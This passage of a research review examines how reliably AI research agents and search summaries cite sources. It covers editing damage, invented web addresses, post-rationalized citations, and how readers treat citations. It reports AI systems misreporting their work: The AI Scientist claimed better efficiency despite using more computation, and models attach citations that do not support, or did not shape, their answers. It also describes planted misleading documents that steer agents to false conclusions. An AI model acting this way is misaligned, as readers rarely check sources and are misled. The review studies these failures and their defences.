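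Further rounds of revision can undo earlier repairs. In a smaller test on 75 questions, Perplexity's agent satisfied 90% of the requests after one revision. After three revisions, its reports satisfied only 66% of all the requests made so far. Sending several requests in one message caused less damage, so it seems better to collect corrections and send them together.

These figures may overstate the harm from correcting a single date, since many of the requests were for new material. The agents also date from 2025. But newer models have similar trouble with other documents. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) tested long editing tasks in 52 fields, from programming to music notation. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4 corrupted an average of 25% of the content over 20 interactions.

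Chen and colleagues also tried giving the revision to a separate model chosen for following instructions well. When requests were about one point, damage fell from 30% to 11% for OpenAI's agent and from 26% to 10% for an open agent, DR Tulu. However, the share of cited claims that the sources supported fell by 30 percentage points instead of 22 for OpenAI's agent, and by 8 instead of 4 for DR Tulu.

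A more direct safeguard is to limit what the editor can change, as RARR does by rejecting large edits. *Incremental Open-Ended Deep Research with Structured Harness* (2026) applies such limits to whole reports. For a small fix, it instructs the agent to resubmit only the affected chapter, with citation markers intact, and not to "polish" a report that has already passed review.

### Where errors enter a report

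Knowing how errors got into a finished report helps in correcting it. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examined three open systems that divide the work among several agents. Searchers extract or summarise web pages, researchers turn the results into notes, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. One system, MS-Agent, also has a reporter that writes the first draft.

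The method checks each agent's sentences against only the text that agent received. If a sentence in the final report lacks proper support, the method works backwards from the orchestrator until it finds an agent that made a mistake. The mistake may be an invented statement or a citation error, such as a dropped link or reliance on a note that had no source. In a sample of 50 sentences, the automatic verdict matched the human one 76% of the time.

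| System | Sentences needing a citation that had adequate support | Errors traced to the orchestrator | Errors that were invented statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | 58.7% | 84.7% | 31% |
| MS-Agent | 28.5% | 52.6% | 11% |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | 100% | 95% |

Most of the errors in AI-Q and MS-Agent were citation errors, which an editor might fix without changing the wording. Some of MS-Agent's reports cited the system's internal notes, which a reader can't open. TrajectoryKit uses a small model throughout, and its errors were mostly fabrications, often a precise statistic attributed to a source that didn't contain it. Hirsch and colleagues think the strength of the model explains this better than the division of labour, but they did not test the same system with different models.

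The orchestrator's share probably overstates how many errors begin there. The search for each error's source starts with the orchestrator and stops at the first mistake it finds. If a researcher invents a fact and the orchestrator then drops its citation, the search counts only the orchestrator's mistake. When Hirsch and colleagues sampled each agent's work separately, AI-Q's researcher made mistakes in 71% of sentences and its orchestrator in 31%. Components that handled one page at a time had error rates between 1% and 15%.

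A claim invented at an early step can also become harder to spot as it moves through the system. In one AI-Q report, a search summary included the claim that a new office of the US Space Force would share its tracking data through joint databases, which none of the retrieved pages mentioned. The researcher copied the claim into a note with the links that came with it, and the orchestrator summarised the note accurately. The resulting sentence in the report cites real articles that don't contain the claim. A checker that compared the report with the notes would accept the sentence, so the report has to be checked against the original pages.

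Hirsch and colleagues tested two simple changes to AI-Q on 50 questions. Giving the orchestrator excerpts from the original pages instead of the researchers' notes raised the share of adequately supported sentences from 64.5% to 69.7%. Telling the orchestrator not to use information without a citation raised it to 69.6%. The standard errors are about four points, so the gains could be due to chance. Neither change noticeably lowered the quality of the reports.

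### Checking again when the sources mislead

Going back to the original pages helps only if they are right. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, tested agents on 100 research tasks in a closed environment where the search results could include false but credible-looking documents, each supporting a particular false conclusion. Without these documents, no report adopted the false conclusions. With one available per task, 54.7% of reports did, averaged over two open agents, each run on three models.

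The models could detect the problem. Zhu and colleagues had kept only documents that five models, including those three, all identified as misleading when checking each one separately with a search engine. During a long research task, however, the same models often used the documents without checking them.

One defence the researchers tried works on the finished report. A second agent, running on the same model as the first, follows these steps:

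1. It picks out the claims that matter to the report's conclusions.
2. It searches for new evidence on each one.
3. It keeps a claim that the evidence supports and corrects one that the evidence contradicts. If the evidence doesn't settle the matter, it qualifies the claim or removes it.
4. It preserves the structure of the original report.

Checking only the important claims saves work and leaves more of the text unchanged, although the agent may misjudge which claims are important. The agent can also qualify an undetermined claim, which changes the text less than FactCorrector's usual rule of deleting it.

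The researchers tested this defence on DeerFlow, one of the open agents, with up to three misleading documents per task. They also tried prompting the agent to verify evidence from the start.

| Defence | Reports adopting the false conclusion, range over three models |
|---|---|
| None | 60–76% |
| Verification prompt | 37–57% |
| Check of the finished report | 20–58% |
| Both | 15–62% |

In the best case, checking the finished report prevented about two thirds of the adoptions. With the weakest model, Intern-S1-Pro, the adoption rate fell only from 76% to 58%, and adding the prompt raised it to 62%.

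The second agent searched the same collection as the first, including the misleading documents, so it could find the page behind a false claim and treat it as new support. Zhu and colleagues think this may explain why the two defences together did worse with Intern-S1-Pro. They kept the collection the same on purpose. This is realistic, because an agent that searches the web twice may well find the same bad page both times, but the results don't show how much a second search of reliable sources would recover.

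The score also doesn't distinguish between correcting a false claim and deleting it, because a report passes if it doesn't endorse the false conclusion. It doesn't measure damage to sound passages either, which Chen and colleagues found to be common. Zhu and colleagues recommend checking evidence as it enters the research as well as at the end.

### Web addresses that never existed

Some citations can't be checked because their web addresses don't lead to a page. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested web addresses cited by ten systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. They counted an address as dead if it returned an error or didn't connect, and a dead address as invented if the Wayback Machine, an archive of web pages, had no copy of it.

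Depending on the system, 5.4% to 18.5% of the web addresses were dead and 3.0% to 13.3% were invented. Google's deep research agent, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, had the highest rates. It gave an average of 113 addresses per question, so a typical report contained about 15 invented ones. OpenAI's deep research agent gave an average of 41, of which one or two were invented, so long reports evidently don't have to contain many invented addresses.

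Rao and colleagues call their estimates of invented addresses lower bounds, but the estimates could also be too high, because a real page that disappeared before the archive copied it would count as invented. It is still useful to separate invented addresses from those that once worked, because only the latter may lead to an archived copy.

For the repair test, three models answered 435 questions with access to a tool that checks whether a web address works. They could replace bad addresses and check again over several rounds. The paper gives two conflicting sets of results, so the table shows both.

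| Model | Dead before repair | Dead after repair, as stated in the text | Dead after repair, from the detailed results | Status unknown after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% | 2.4% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% | 0.7% | 10.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 20.2% |

Even the less favourable figure for GPT-5.1 is a reduction of 85%. The tool could not classify some addresses, often because a site blocked automated visits. When Rao and colleagues opened 600 of those in a browser, 11% were dead. If that rate held for the 19.7% of GPT-5.1's addresses that the tool could not classify, its true figure after repair would be about 2.4 + 19.7 × 0.11 ≈ 4.6%.

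The repair also depends on the model acting on the tool's results. A much smaller model, GPT-5 nano, kept proposing addresses that the tool had already rejected. After up to 14 rounds, 7.5% of its final addresses still didn't work.

The tool doesn't check whether a working link leads to the right document, or whether that document supports the sentence citing it, so a model could pass the test by replacing a dead link with a link to any live page.

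### When no single real work fits

CiteAnchor, released in October 2026, checks whether a reference identifies a real work and corrects the reference only if it can determine which work was meant. Tong, Nie and Zhang (*CITEANCHOR*, 2026) designed it mainly for the reference lists of scientific papers. To find faulty references, it searches library databases and, if necessary, the web, then compares the title, authors and other details with the records it finds.

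CiteAnchor then decides separately whether it can identify the source. If the evidence points to exactly one real work, it returns a corrected reference. If no work fits, or several do, it reports the fault without correcting the reference.

One reference gave the title of a real paper, *ATOM3D*, but seven of the ten authors it listed were not among the paper's 13. The title identified the paper, so CiteAnchor corrected the authors. Another reference named a survey on the efficient deployment of language models but gave a different paper's preprint number. Some web pages repeated this reference, but no library record contained the title. CiteAnchor offered no correction, while a model with ordinary web search accepted the reference as real.

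A link checker would probably have passed the second reference too. In the researchers' collection, 39 of the references with no identifiable source included a preprint number. Of those numbers, 35 led to real papers, but none of the papers had the cited title.

The collection contains 423 faulty references from real papers. Human annotators could identify the intended work for 252 of them but not for the other 171. The table compares CiteAnchor with web search, both using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. The counts are calculated from the published percentages.

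| Outcome | Web search | CiteAnchor |
|---|---|---|
| Correct source returned, out of 252 | 194 | 158 |
| Wrong source returned, out of 252 | 21 | 8 |
| Fault reported and correction rightly withheld, out of 171 | 53 | 158 |
| Overall success | 58.4% | 74.7% |

Web search repaired more references than CiteAnchor, which scored higher overall only because it withheld corrections when there was no reliable replacement. At these rates, web search would score higher if fewer than about 19% of the faulty references had no identifiable source, compared with 40% in this collection. But the score counts a wrong correction and a missing one as equally bad. In a reference list, a wrong correction is probably worse, because it looks as if somebody has checked it.

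A smaller open model using web search found the right work for 129 of the recoverable references but kept the faulty author list in 70 cases. CiteAnchor avoids this mistake by copying the new details from the database records it retrieves.

False alarms are less of a problem for CiteAnchor than for many claim checkers. Among 3,356 real references, it flagged 378 of the 467 faulty ones and 54 of the 2,889 sound ones, so about seven in eight flags were right. A flag doesn't show who or what caused the fault. Tong and colleagues intend the system to help human reviewers, who can inspect the records behind each decision.

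## Whether a cited source supports the sentence and shaped it

A cited source can be real and still not support the sentence that cites it. It can also support the sentence without having influenced what the model wrote. How often these failures occur depends partly on when the system chooses its sources.

### Citing before, during or after the writing

Most citing systems retrieve documents first and give them to the model with the question, which is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The model then adds citations as it writes. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, a 2025 survey, found that 58% of the methods that draw on outside documents retrieve them before writing.

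In a stricter design, the system chooses passages for each sentence before writing and composes the sentence from them. The citation is then more likely to show where a fact came from, although the model can still add something from memory.

Other systems, including RARR, write the answer first and then look for sources. They make up 18% of the methods in the survey. In a mixed design, the model reads retrieved documents while it writes, but a separate search supplies the citations, so the answer may cite a document the model never read. *C²-Cite* (2026) describes methods that instead use signals inside the model to trace a finished answer back to its sources.

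*Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compares citing while writing with citing afterwards, mostly using Llama 3.1 8B. On ALCE, a collection of questions that need sourced answers, the most advanced method for citing afterwards included 75% of the expected citations, compared with 37% for its citing-while-writing counterpart. On FEVER's claims, citing while writing covered only 27% of the expected citations but scored 94% for correctness, while citing afterwards covered 74% and scored 75%. The size of this trade-off is hard to judge because the paper defines correctness as the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which could not reach 94% if recall were anywhere near 27%.

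### Three tests of one citation

A program can check whether a cited source exists by looking it up, but someone has to read both the source and the sentence to check whether the source supports it. Readers can't tell from the text whether the source influenced the answer. Some researchers use "faithfulness" to mean support, but in this report "citation faithfulness" means only influence.

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with the question "What is the capital of Germany?" The model answers "Berlin". It has two documents, one stating that Berlin is the capital and another praising Berlin's night-life.

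| Document cited | How the model got there | Exists | Supports the answer | Influenced the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, on the capital | It took the answer from the document | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1, on the capital | It already knew the answer and found a document that agreed | Yes | Yes | No |
| 2, on night-life | It already knew the answer and found the word "Berlin" | Yes | No | No |

Readers can't tell the first two rows apart. Wallat and colleagues call what happens in the last two rows post-rationalization. They define a citation as faithful only if the model had the document while writing and the document both supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. A source found after the answer is written can't meet this definition, however good it is.

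### How often cited sources support the sentence

Studies of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, show how much support rates depend on the test. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) checked summaries for trending searches. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) used health questions. For the New York Times, the AI start-up Oumi analysed 4,326 searches, and The Decoder reported the results in *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*.

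Other studies tested research tools. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2026) checked investment reports from four commercial agents. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) ran a research agent on 14 models, 11 of them commercial. *DeepTRACE* (2025) audited AI search engines and research agents. Rao and colleagues quote results from DeepResearch Bench, a 2025 set of 100 research tasks.

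| Study | System and date | What the percentage counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | AI Overviews, March–April 2026 | Claims that the cited pages support | 89.0% |
| Agnoli and colleagues | AI Overviews on health, September 2026 | Cited statements that a cited page supports, adjusted for checker errors | 56.7% |
| Oumi | AI Overviews, late 2025 and early 2026 | Correct answers that the linked sources confirm | 63% with Gemini 2, 44% with Gemini 3 |
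| Haque and colleagues | Research agents, 2025 versions | Claims that their cited source supports | OpenAI 86.0%, Perplexity 75.6%, Gemini 69.6%, Grok 53.2% |
| Onweller and colleagues | Commercial models in one agent, published May 2026 | Pairs of sentence and citation in which the page supports the facts | 39–77% |
| *DeepTRACE* | Research agents, 2025 | Citation accuracy | 40–80% |
| DeepResearch Bench | Research and search tools, 2025 | Claims that the page at the cited address supports | 78–94% |

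The 89% and 57% figures for AI Overviews come from different questions and different checkers, so the gap doesn't mean that AI Overviews got worse between April and September. Agnoli and colleagues adjusted their result because their checker was too strict in 16 of its 19 disagreements with human coders. In the trending-search study, 7.0% of the claims counted as unsupported because the text that the researchers could retrieve didn't address them, though some may have had support elsewhere on the page. Another 4.1% conflicted with their sources. Google says that the Oumi study has "serious holes".

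In one case, a parent asked about a child who had bumped their head, and the overview included advice to keep the child awake, which none of the cited pages recommended.

A support rate also leaves out statements that have no citation. In the health overviews, 20.8% of statements were uncited factual claims. Overviews with no sources were more common for high-risk questions (17.6%) than for low-risk ones (6.4%). A system could reach a 100% support rate by citing a source for only one easily supported sentence, so any support rate should be reported with the share of uncited claims.

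Even the ranking of systems changes between tests. OpenAI's agent had the highest rate on investment reports. But in the DeepResearch Bench results that Haque and colleagues also list, it had the lowest rate of the same four companies' agents, at 78.0%, and Perplexity's had the highest, at 90.2%.

Onweller and colleagues found that the pages commercial models cited often didn't support the specific facts, even though at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic. More searching made this worse. When the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of citations that passed the fact check fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers suspect that models confuse facts when they combine too many pages. Their scoring may exaggerate the problem, since it counts a citation at the end of a passage as the source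 for every uncited sentence before it.

Newer tools have been scored for evidence, but these scores are not support rates. In *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT's research agent with GPT-6 scored 86.1 out of 100 for evidence and Qwen's scored 39.6. The scores combine ratings of each report with comparisons between reports. The automatic judge agreed with people about evidence in only 58.75% of the sampled pairs, the lowest of the five qualities tested.

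Accuracy can also rise while citation support falls. Between Oumi's two tests, the share of answers that were correct rose from 85% to 91%, but the share of correct answers backed up by their links fell. Agnoli and colleagues found no relation between an overview's accuracy and how well its citations supported it. A model that answers correctly from memory and then attaches a poor link would produce this pattern, but other faults would too.

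### Planting a phrase to see whether the citation moves

Wallat and colleagues tested indirectly whether cited documents shaped the answers. If a citation marks the document that an answer came from, adding a stray phrase to another document shouldn't change the citation. They used questions from the Natural Questions dataset and Command R+, a large model that the company Cohere trained to cite documents.

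1. The model answers a question from five retrieved passages and cites them.
2. The researchers copy a short cited phrase, such as "Emperor Penguin", to the end of a different document.
3. The model answers again with the altered document among its sources.
4. The researchers count how often the model now cites that document for the phrase.

Among answers that repeated the phrase, the model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when the document was random, 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the first answer had cited it for something else. Between 63% and 70% of answers repeated the phrase.

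The 57% is how often a planted phrase attracted a citation in one model, which is different from the share of ordinary citations that are unfaithful. Command R+ can also cite several documents for one phrase, so the altered document may sometimes have been cited alongside the original document instead of replacing it. Later work sometimes treats the 57% as a general rate. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), for example, states that up to 57% of citations in current systems are post-rationalized, and Wallat and colleagues describe their own result in similar terms.

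### A controlled repeat with trained search agents

In September 2026, Khan and Bhuyan (*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*) repeated the experiment with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and stricter rules. Every sentence had to end with exactly one citation, so an altered passage could gain a citation only if the original source lost it.

In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article about him. The researchers then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited that summary, although the first article was still available.

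Khan and Bhuyan also added a control, in which the model sees the same passages without the planted words:

effect of planting = share citing the passage with the planted words − share citing it without them

In the main test, the words go into a retrieved passage that the model had not cited for the claim. Removing them restores the original input, and the model is set to give the same answer to the same input, so the second share is zero. The control matters more for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. If a citation anywhere in the answer counts, the rate for these passages is 79% to 90% with planting and 100% without it, so planting does not explain the high rate. If only citations for the planted claim count, the effect is 11 to 20 percentage points.

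The researchers then compared the Qwen model with three search agents that other teams had built from it. Those teams used reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. The table shows the effect of planting in the main test, in percentage points.

| Questions | Original model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
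| QAMPARI | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
| HAGRID | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
| RAGTruth | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

The original model's citation moved for 145 of 1,123 claims (13%) on the first three sets, which use Wikipedia. The rate was much lower on RAGTruth, which uses other web text, so no single rate describes the model.

Training for correct answers did not detectably make citations more faithful. The only difference unlikely to be due to chance was on RAGTruth, where R-Search's citations became less faithful. The lack of improvement makes sense, because the agents' rewards did not depend on which passage they cited. Khan and Bhuyan suggest adding the planting test to training and penalising a model whenever its citation follows the planted words.

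The test would probably have detected a change of about seven points but could have missed smaller improvements. The agents also worked under unfamiliar conditions, with five fixed passages and no ability to search. Search-R1 declined to answer 52% of the QAMPARI questions. The results may differ when agents choose their own evidence.

A moved citation doesn't prove that the answer came from memory, because the model may have taken Ledger's name from the article and then placed the citation by matching words. Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge that the model may simply be following its instruction to answer from the passages, since the cited passage now contains the words. They have not checked by hand how often this applies. Still, a citation that four stray words can move is poor evidence of where an answer came from.

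Evidence from inside a model also points to word matching. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What is the capital of Uganda?", once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one. They copied internal signals from one run into the other to see which ones made the model start a citation. Citing depended heavily on whether the name in the question, "Uganda", had also appeared in the document. The model's internal state at the answer was not among the strongest influences. The process that triggers a citation may therefore be partly separate from the one that finds the answer. The study tested one small model on single-fact questions, so larger models may work differently.

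### The case for linking every claim to its evidence

Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Fluent to Verifiable* that AI has made research reports easy to write but not to check. In one example, an automated research system called The AI Scientist set out to reduce the computation needed to train a model. Its method raised accuracy but used 23% more computation, and the system still reported better efficiency. Reviewers spent hours reading code and logs to find out what had happened. An ordinary reference list would not have helped, because the report lacked a link between the claim and the system's own results.

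Rasheed and colleagues propose a permanent record that connects sources to reasoning steps and reasoning steps to claims. Each link states its type, such as "supports" or "contradicts". They would judge such records by four measures:

- the share of claims that a reader can trace back to a source
- the share of cited sources that really support their claims
- the share of conflicts between sources that the system reports
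- the average time an expert needs to check a claim

They argue that activity logs don't already provide this, because logs show what a system did but not why a source supports a conclusion. They also argue that better models won't make such records unnecessary, because a reader of a correct report still needs to know which of its dozens of sources supports each claim. Both arguments are convincing. However, a model also writes the reasoning steps in the record, so they could be post-rationalized just as citations can. The record makes a claim easier to check, but it may not accurately show how the model reached that claim.

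Such a record should also keep different verdicts separate. *AgenticFinBench* (2026) judges whether an agent's own research record supports a claim separately from whether the claim is true, since an agent can accurately report an inaccurate page. In *Claim-Gated Source-Risk Auditing for Generative Search*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026) propose tying each decision to a particular version of a passage, which matters because web pages change. They also propose recording whether an answer omits a relationship that affects how readers should interpret a source, such as a reviewer's ties to a manufacturer. So far they have only tested whether their software follows these rules on artificial records, not whether it finds real omissions.

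### When a source found afterwards is enough

A source only needs to support a sentence to be useful for checking a fact or adding references to an article. A reader can use the first document to check whether Berlin is the capital of Germany, even if the model didn't use it. Saxena and colleagues recommend citing after writing as the first choice for high-stakes uses, partly because it covers more of the expected sources. In their human evaluation, the cited evidence supported every claim in 78% of answers cited afterwards and 69% of those cited during writing.

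But searching with the draft's own sentence tends to find pages that agree with it, as happened with RARR's draft about peaches. A system that adds citations after drafting should therefore search with neutral questions and show the reader any source that disagrees.

Whether a source shaped an answer matters when someone needs to explain or predict what a system does. *The Deterministic Horizon* gives the example of a compliance assistant that attributes a ruling to paragraph 7 of a document. If the model relied on memory, the paragraph doesn't explain the ruling, and changing it may not change future rulings. A hospital that updates its guidelines needs to know that its system uses the new text, because an answer from memory could match the guideline today and be wrong after the next revision. Anyone tracing an error also needs to know whether the answer came from the cited page, because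 correcting that page won't fix an answer that came from somewhere else.

For these purposes, *The Deterministic Horizon* proposes removing the cited document and measuring the change:

influence = probability of the claim with the document − probability without it

This score measures whether the claim depends on the document, which is not quite the same as whether the model used it. A model that read "Berlin" in the first document would probably still answer "Berlin" without it, so the score would be close to zero. Such a score is still useful for the compliance assistant, because it shows that the ruling would be the same without the cited paragraph.

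## What readers do with citations

Readers usually don't look at the sources an answer cites, yet citations tend to make them trust the answer more. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) studied both with 303 people who asked a chatbot their own questions.

### Trust with relevant, random and no citations

Each participant asked ten questions on any subject. ChatGPT answered, and the website cut every answer to at most three sentences. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see zero, one or five citations. The citations appeared as bracketed numbers, and moving the mouse over a number displayed a web address. After each answer, participants rated their trust in it from 1 to 10.

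The cited pages did not influence the answers. For relevant citations, the system searched Google for pages that matched the finished answer. For random citations, it showed web addresses found for earlier participants' questions.

| Citations shown | Answers rated | Average trust |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,064 | 7.73 |
| One | 959 | 8.10 |
| Five | 1,017 | 8.17 |

Citations raised trust by about 0.4 points, and five citations raised it no more than one did. The increase is small, since individual ratings had a standard deviation of more than 2 points. It is also less certain than the paper suggests, because the analysis treats all the ratings as independent although each person gave about ten.

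The averages in the table combine relevant and random citations. A regression that adjusts for participants' age, education and other characteristics separates them:

- relevant citations compared with none: +0.394
- random citations compared with relevant ones: −0.268
- random citations compared with none: 0.394 − 0.268 = +0.126

Random citations therefore raised trust slightly overall, by 0.126 points, about a third as much as relevant ones. Ding and colleagues state that trust rose even with random citations, but they report no test of that increase across all answers, and an increase that small could easily be due to chance.

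The gap between relevant and random citations is also hard to explain. The two looked identical until a participant moved the mouse over a citation number, and the website recorded this for only 193 of the 1,976 cited answers (9.77%). For those answers alone to produce the average gap of 0.27, their ratings would have had to fall by nearly three points. But the checked answers with random citations averaged 7.55, and participants' ratings of later answers did not clearly change after they checked a citation. Part of the gap may come from chance differences between the 87 people who saw random citations and the 110 who saw relevant ones.

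Among the checked answers, those with random citations averaged 7.55, slightly below the 7.73 for answers without citations. The difference could be due to chance.

Participants gave lower ratings to the answers they checked, but they may have chosen to check answers they already doubted. Ding and colleagues favour this explanation, drawing on the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that trusting someone means not monitoring them, as when a customer leaves a mechanic alone with the car. The researchers did not randomly assign participants to check answers, so the lower ratings don't show that checking reduced trust.

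A "check" in this experiment also meant only moving the mouse over a citation number, which revealed an address. Of the people who saw five citations, 58% checked at least once, compared with 25% of those who saw one, but people with five numbers on the screen also had more chances to cross one by accident. The researchers did not measure whether the answers were true, so the ratings can't show whether people's trust was justified. People might also treat a long report differently from a three-sentence answer.

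A much larger experiment supports the main finding. Li and Aral (*Human Trust in AI Search*, 2025) showed text from Google's AI Overviews to 4,927 people chosen to represent US adults. References with broken or invented links raised trust about as much as references with valid links. The effect was clear for only three of the nine topics, including inflation and jobs replaced by AI. *Trust Me on This* (2026) likewise found that trust in answers based on retrieved documents did not always match their quality.

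### How often people open a source

The best evidence on everyday behaviour comes from browsing records. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) followed 900 US adults during March 2025 for the polling organisation Pew Research Center. The participants visited Google's results pages 91,121 times, and about 18% of their searches produced an AI Overview.

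For *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) had 308 people use an AI model to help them answer difficult questions, each with two possible answers. For *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine systems.

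| Study | What counts as using a source | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chapekis and colleagues | Clicking a source cited in an AI Overview | 1% of visits |
| Ding and colleagues | Moving the mouse over a citation | 10% of cited answers |
| Ouyang and Narechania | Clicking a reference | 12% for ChatGPT, the highest of nine systems |
| Kim and colleagues | Clicking at least one source | 26% of answers with sources |

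The 1% for Google may be slightly too low, because Chapekis and colleagues counted only the first three links in each overview and collected the overviews in April, by which time some may have changed. Many searches also don't call for checking. Still, people who saw an overview also clicked ordinary results less often, on 8% of visits compared with 15% when there was no overview, and were more likely to stop browsing altogether. These differences remained after the researchers adjusted for the wording of the search, but browsing records can't prove that the overviews caused them.

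People probably check more when they are given a task, and even more when somebody is watching. In a preliminary study, Kim and colleagues asked 16 people to think aloud as they worked, and the click rate was 64%. Average click rates also hide large differences between people. In the main experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked a source, while 45 did so every time they could.

Some people check answers without using the citations. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, tracked the pages that 199 people opened while answering six questions with a chatbot. The chatbot gave links with its answers but was wrong half the time. Eighty-two people consulted websites other than AI tools for every question, while 63 never did. The chatbot had linked to only 1% of the pages participants opened on those sites. A "Web Search" button below the chatbot probably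 contributed to this, but the result still suggests that people who want to check an answer often prefer to run their own search.

People were more likely to check the answer on other websites if they had little trust in chatbots or thought the question was hard for one, but not if the chatbot was wrong. Those who opened more non-AI pages were no more accurate, although those who consulted other AI tools were more accurate.

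### Do sources help people reject a wrong answer?

To test this directly, Kim and colleagues prepared a right and a wrong AI answer to each question and randomly varied whether an answer came with an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither. The table shows how often participants gave the right answer themselves.

| Shown with the AI's answer | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
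|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Sources helped in every comparison, although the gain was small when the AI's answer was right and came with an explanation. An explanation made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right. The low scores in the last column partly reflect the choice of questions, which fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly. Even so, more than two thirds of participants still accepted a wrong answer when sources were available.

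The best format depends on how often the AI is right. Compared with sources alone, adding an explanation raised accuracy by 6.5 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when it was wrong. Adding an explanation therefore improves overall accuracy if the AI is right more than 8.7 ÷ (8.7 + 6.5), or about 57%, of the time. Most current systems should be well above that on ordinary questions. With explanations, their users would get more right answers overall but would also accept more of the AI's errors.

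When the AI was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who ignored the sources. The researchers did not randomly assign people to open sources, so part of this difference may come from the kind of person who does. Every source in the study was also real and relevant, whereas the pages cited by systems in actual use often fail to support the sentence they are attached to.

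A visible contradiction seemed to help participants about as much as sources did. In three of the wrong answers, the explanation contradicted the conclusion. One answer was that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. Participants answered correctly 30.3% of the time when the wrong answer contained such a contradiction and 16.7% when it did not. Some of this difference may be due to the questions, which were not the same in the two groups.

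### Highlighted passages and warnings

Some systems colour parts of an answer to show how confident the model is in them. Li and Aral tested this with orange for low confidence and green for high confidence. Trust fell when the answer contained only orange passages, and fell less when it contained both colours. People who saw the colours also clicked less and spent less time on the results. The experiment did not measure whether the colours helped people tell true statements from false ones. A warning that makes people doubt the whole answer could lead them to reject true statements too.

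*HoT* (2025) warns that highlighting may also fool people into accepting wrong answers. In its method, a model marks facts in its answer and the matching facts in the question. The paper suggests showing a confidence level for each mark. When another model rated the marks, it gave low confidence to 13.8% of those in wrong answers and 6.0% of those in right answers. But it gave high confidence to 73.0% of the marks in wrong answers. A reader who relied on these ratings would often be misled, though the test did not include any readers.

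### Verdicts and corrections that readers can see

Showing readers a verdict on each statement had a much larger effect in a recent experiment. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, Law, Li and colleagues (2026) showed 90 people ten statements about visits to an online shop. Four were false, including one that the United States had over 2,000 times as many sessions as Colombia, when the ratio in the data was 1,844.

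A third of the participants saw only the statements. Another third also saw the program code behind them and its output. The rest saw a panel with the steps of the analysis, in which any value that conflicted with the statement appeared in red. Participants rated each statement from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate).

| Shown with the statement | True statements | False statements |
|---|---|---|
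| Nothing | 1.11 | 1.63 |
| Code and output | 2.40 | 0.03 |
| Analysis with errors in red | 2.79 | −2.17 |

Without help, people rated the false statements slightly higher than the true ones. Code made people less sure of the false statements, while the red marks led most people to reject them.

Two features of the experiment favoured the verdicts. The panel was already open, so readers could see the evidence without clicking or moving the mouse. This may explain much of the difference from ordinary citations, which few people open. Law and colleagues also tested only correct verdicts, whereas fewer than half of the checker's flags in the cardiology audit marked real errors. A red mark on a true statement could make readers reject it. The researchers caution that they measured how accurate the statements seemed, and that people might not make better decisions as a result.

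A system can also tell the reader that it made a mistake. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, Sen and Lee (2026) had 120 people chat with a friendly chatbot called Drew, which made a false health claim, for example that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Later, either Drew, a second chatbot presented as an expert, or a web page corrected the claim. Sen and Lee found no clear difference in how much the three corrections reduced belief in the claim. But people rated Drew's trustworthiness at 5.59 out of 7 when it corrected itself, compared with 4.79 when the expert chatbot corrected it and 4.76 when the web page did.

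Sen and Lee conclude that self-correction avoids damage to a chatbot's credibility. Their experiment had no group in which Drew made no mistake, so it can't quite show this. It does suggest that people trust a chatbot more if the correction comes from the chatbot itself. It is less clear whether they should, since a more trusted chatbot might also be more convincing the next time it is wrong.

### Corrections that readers cannot see

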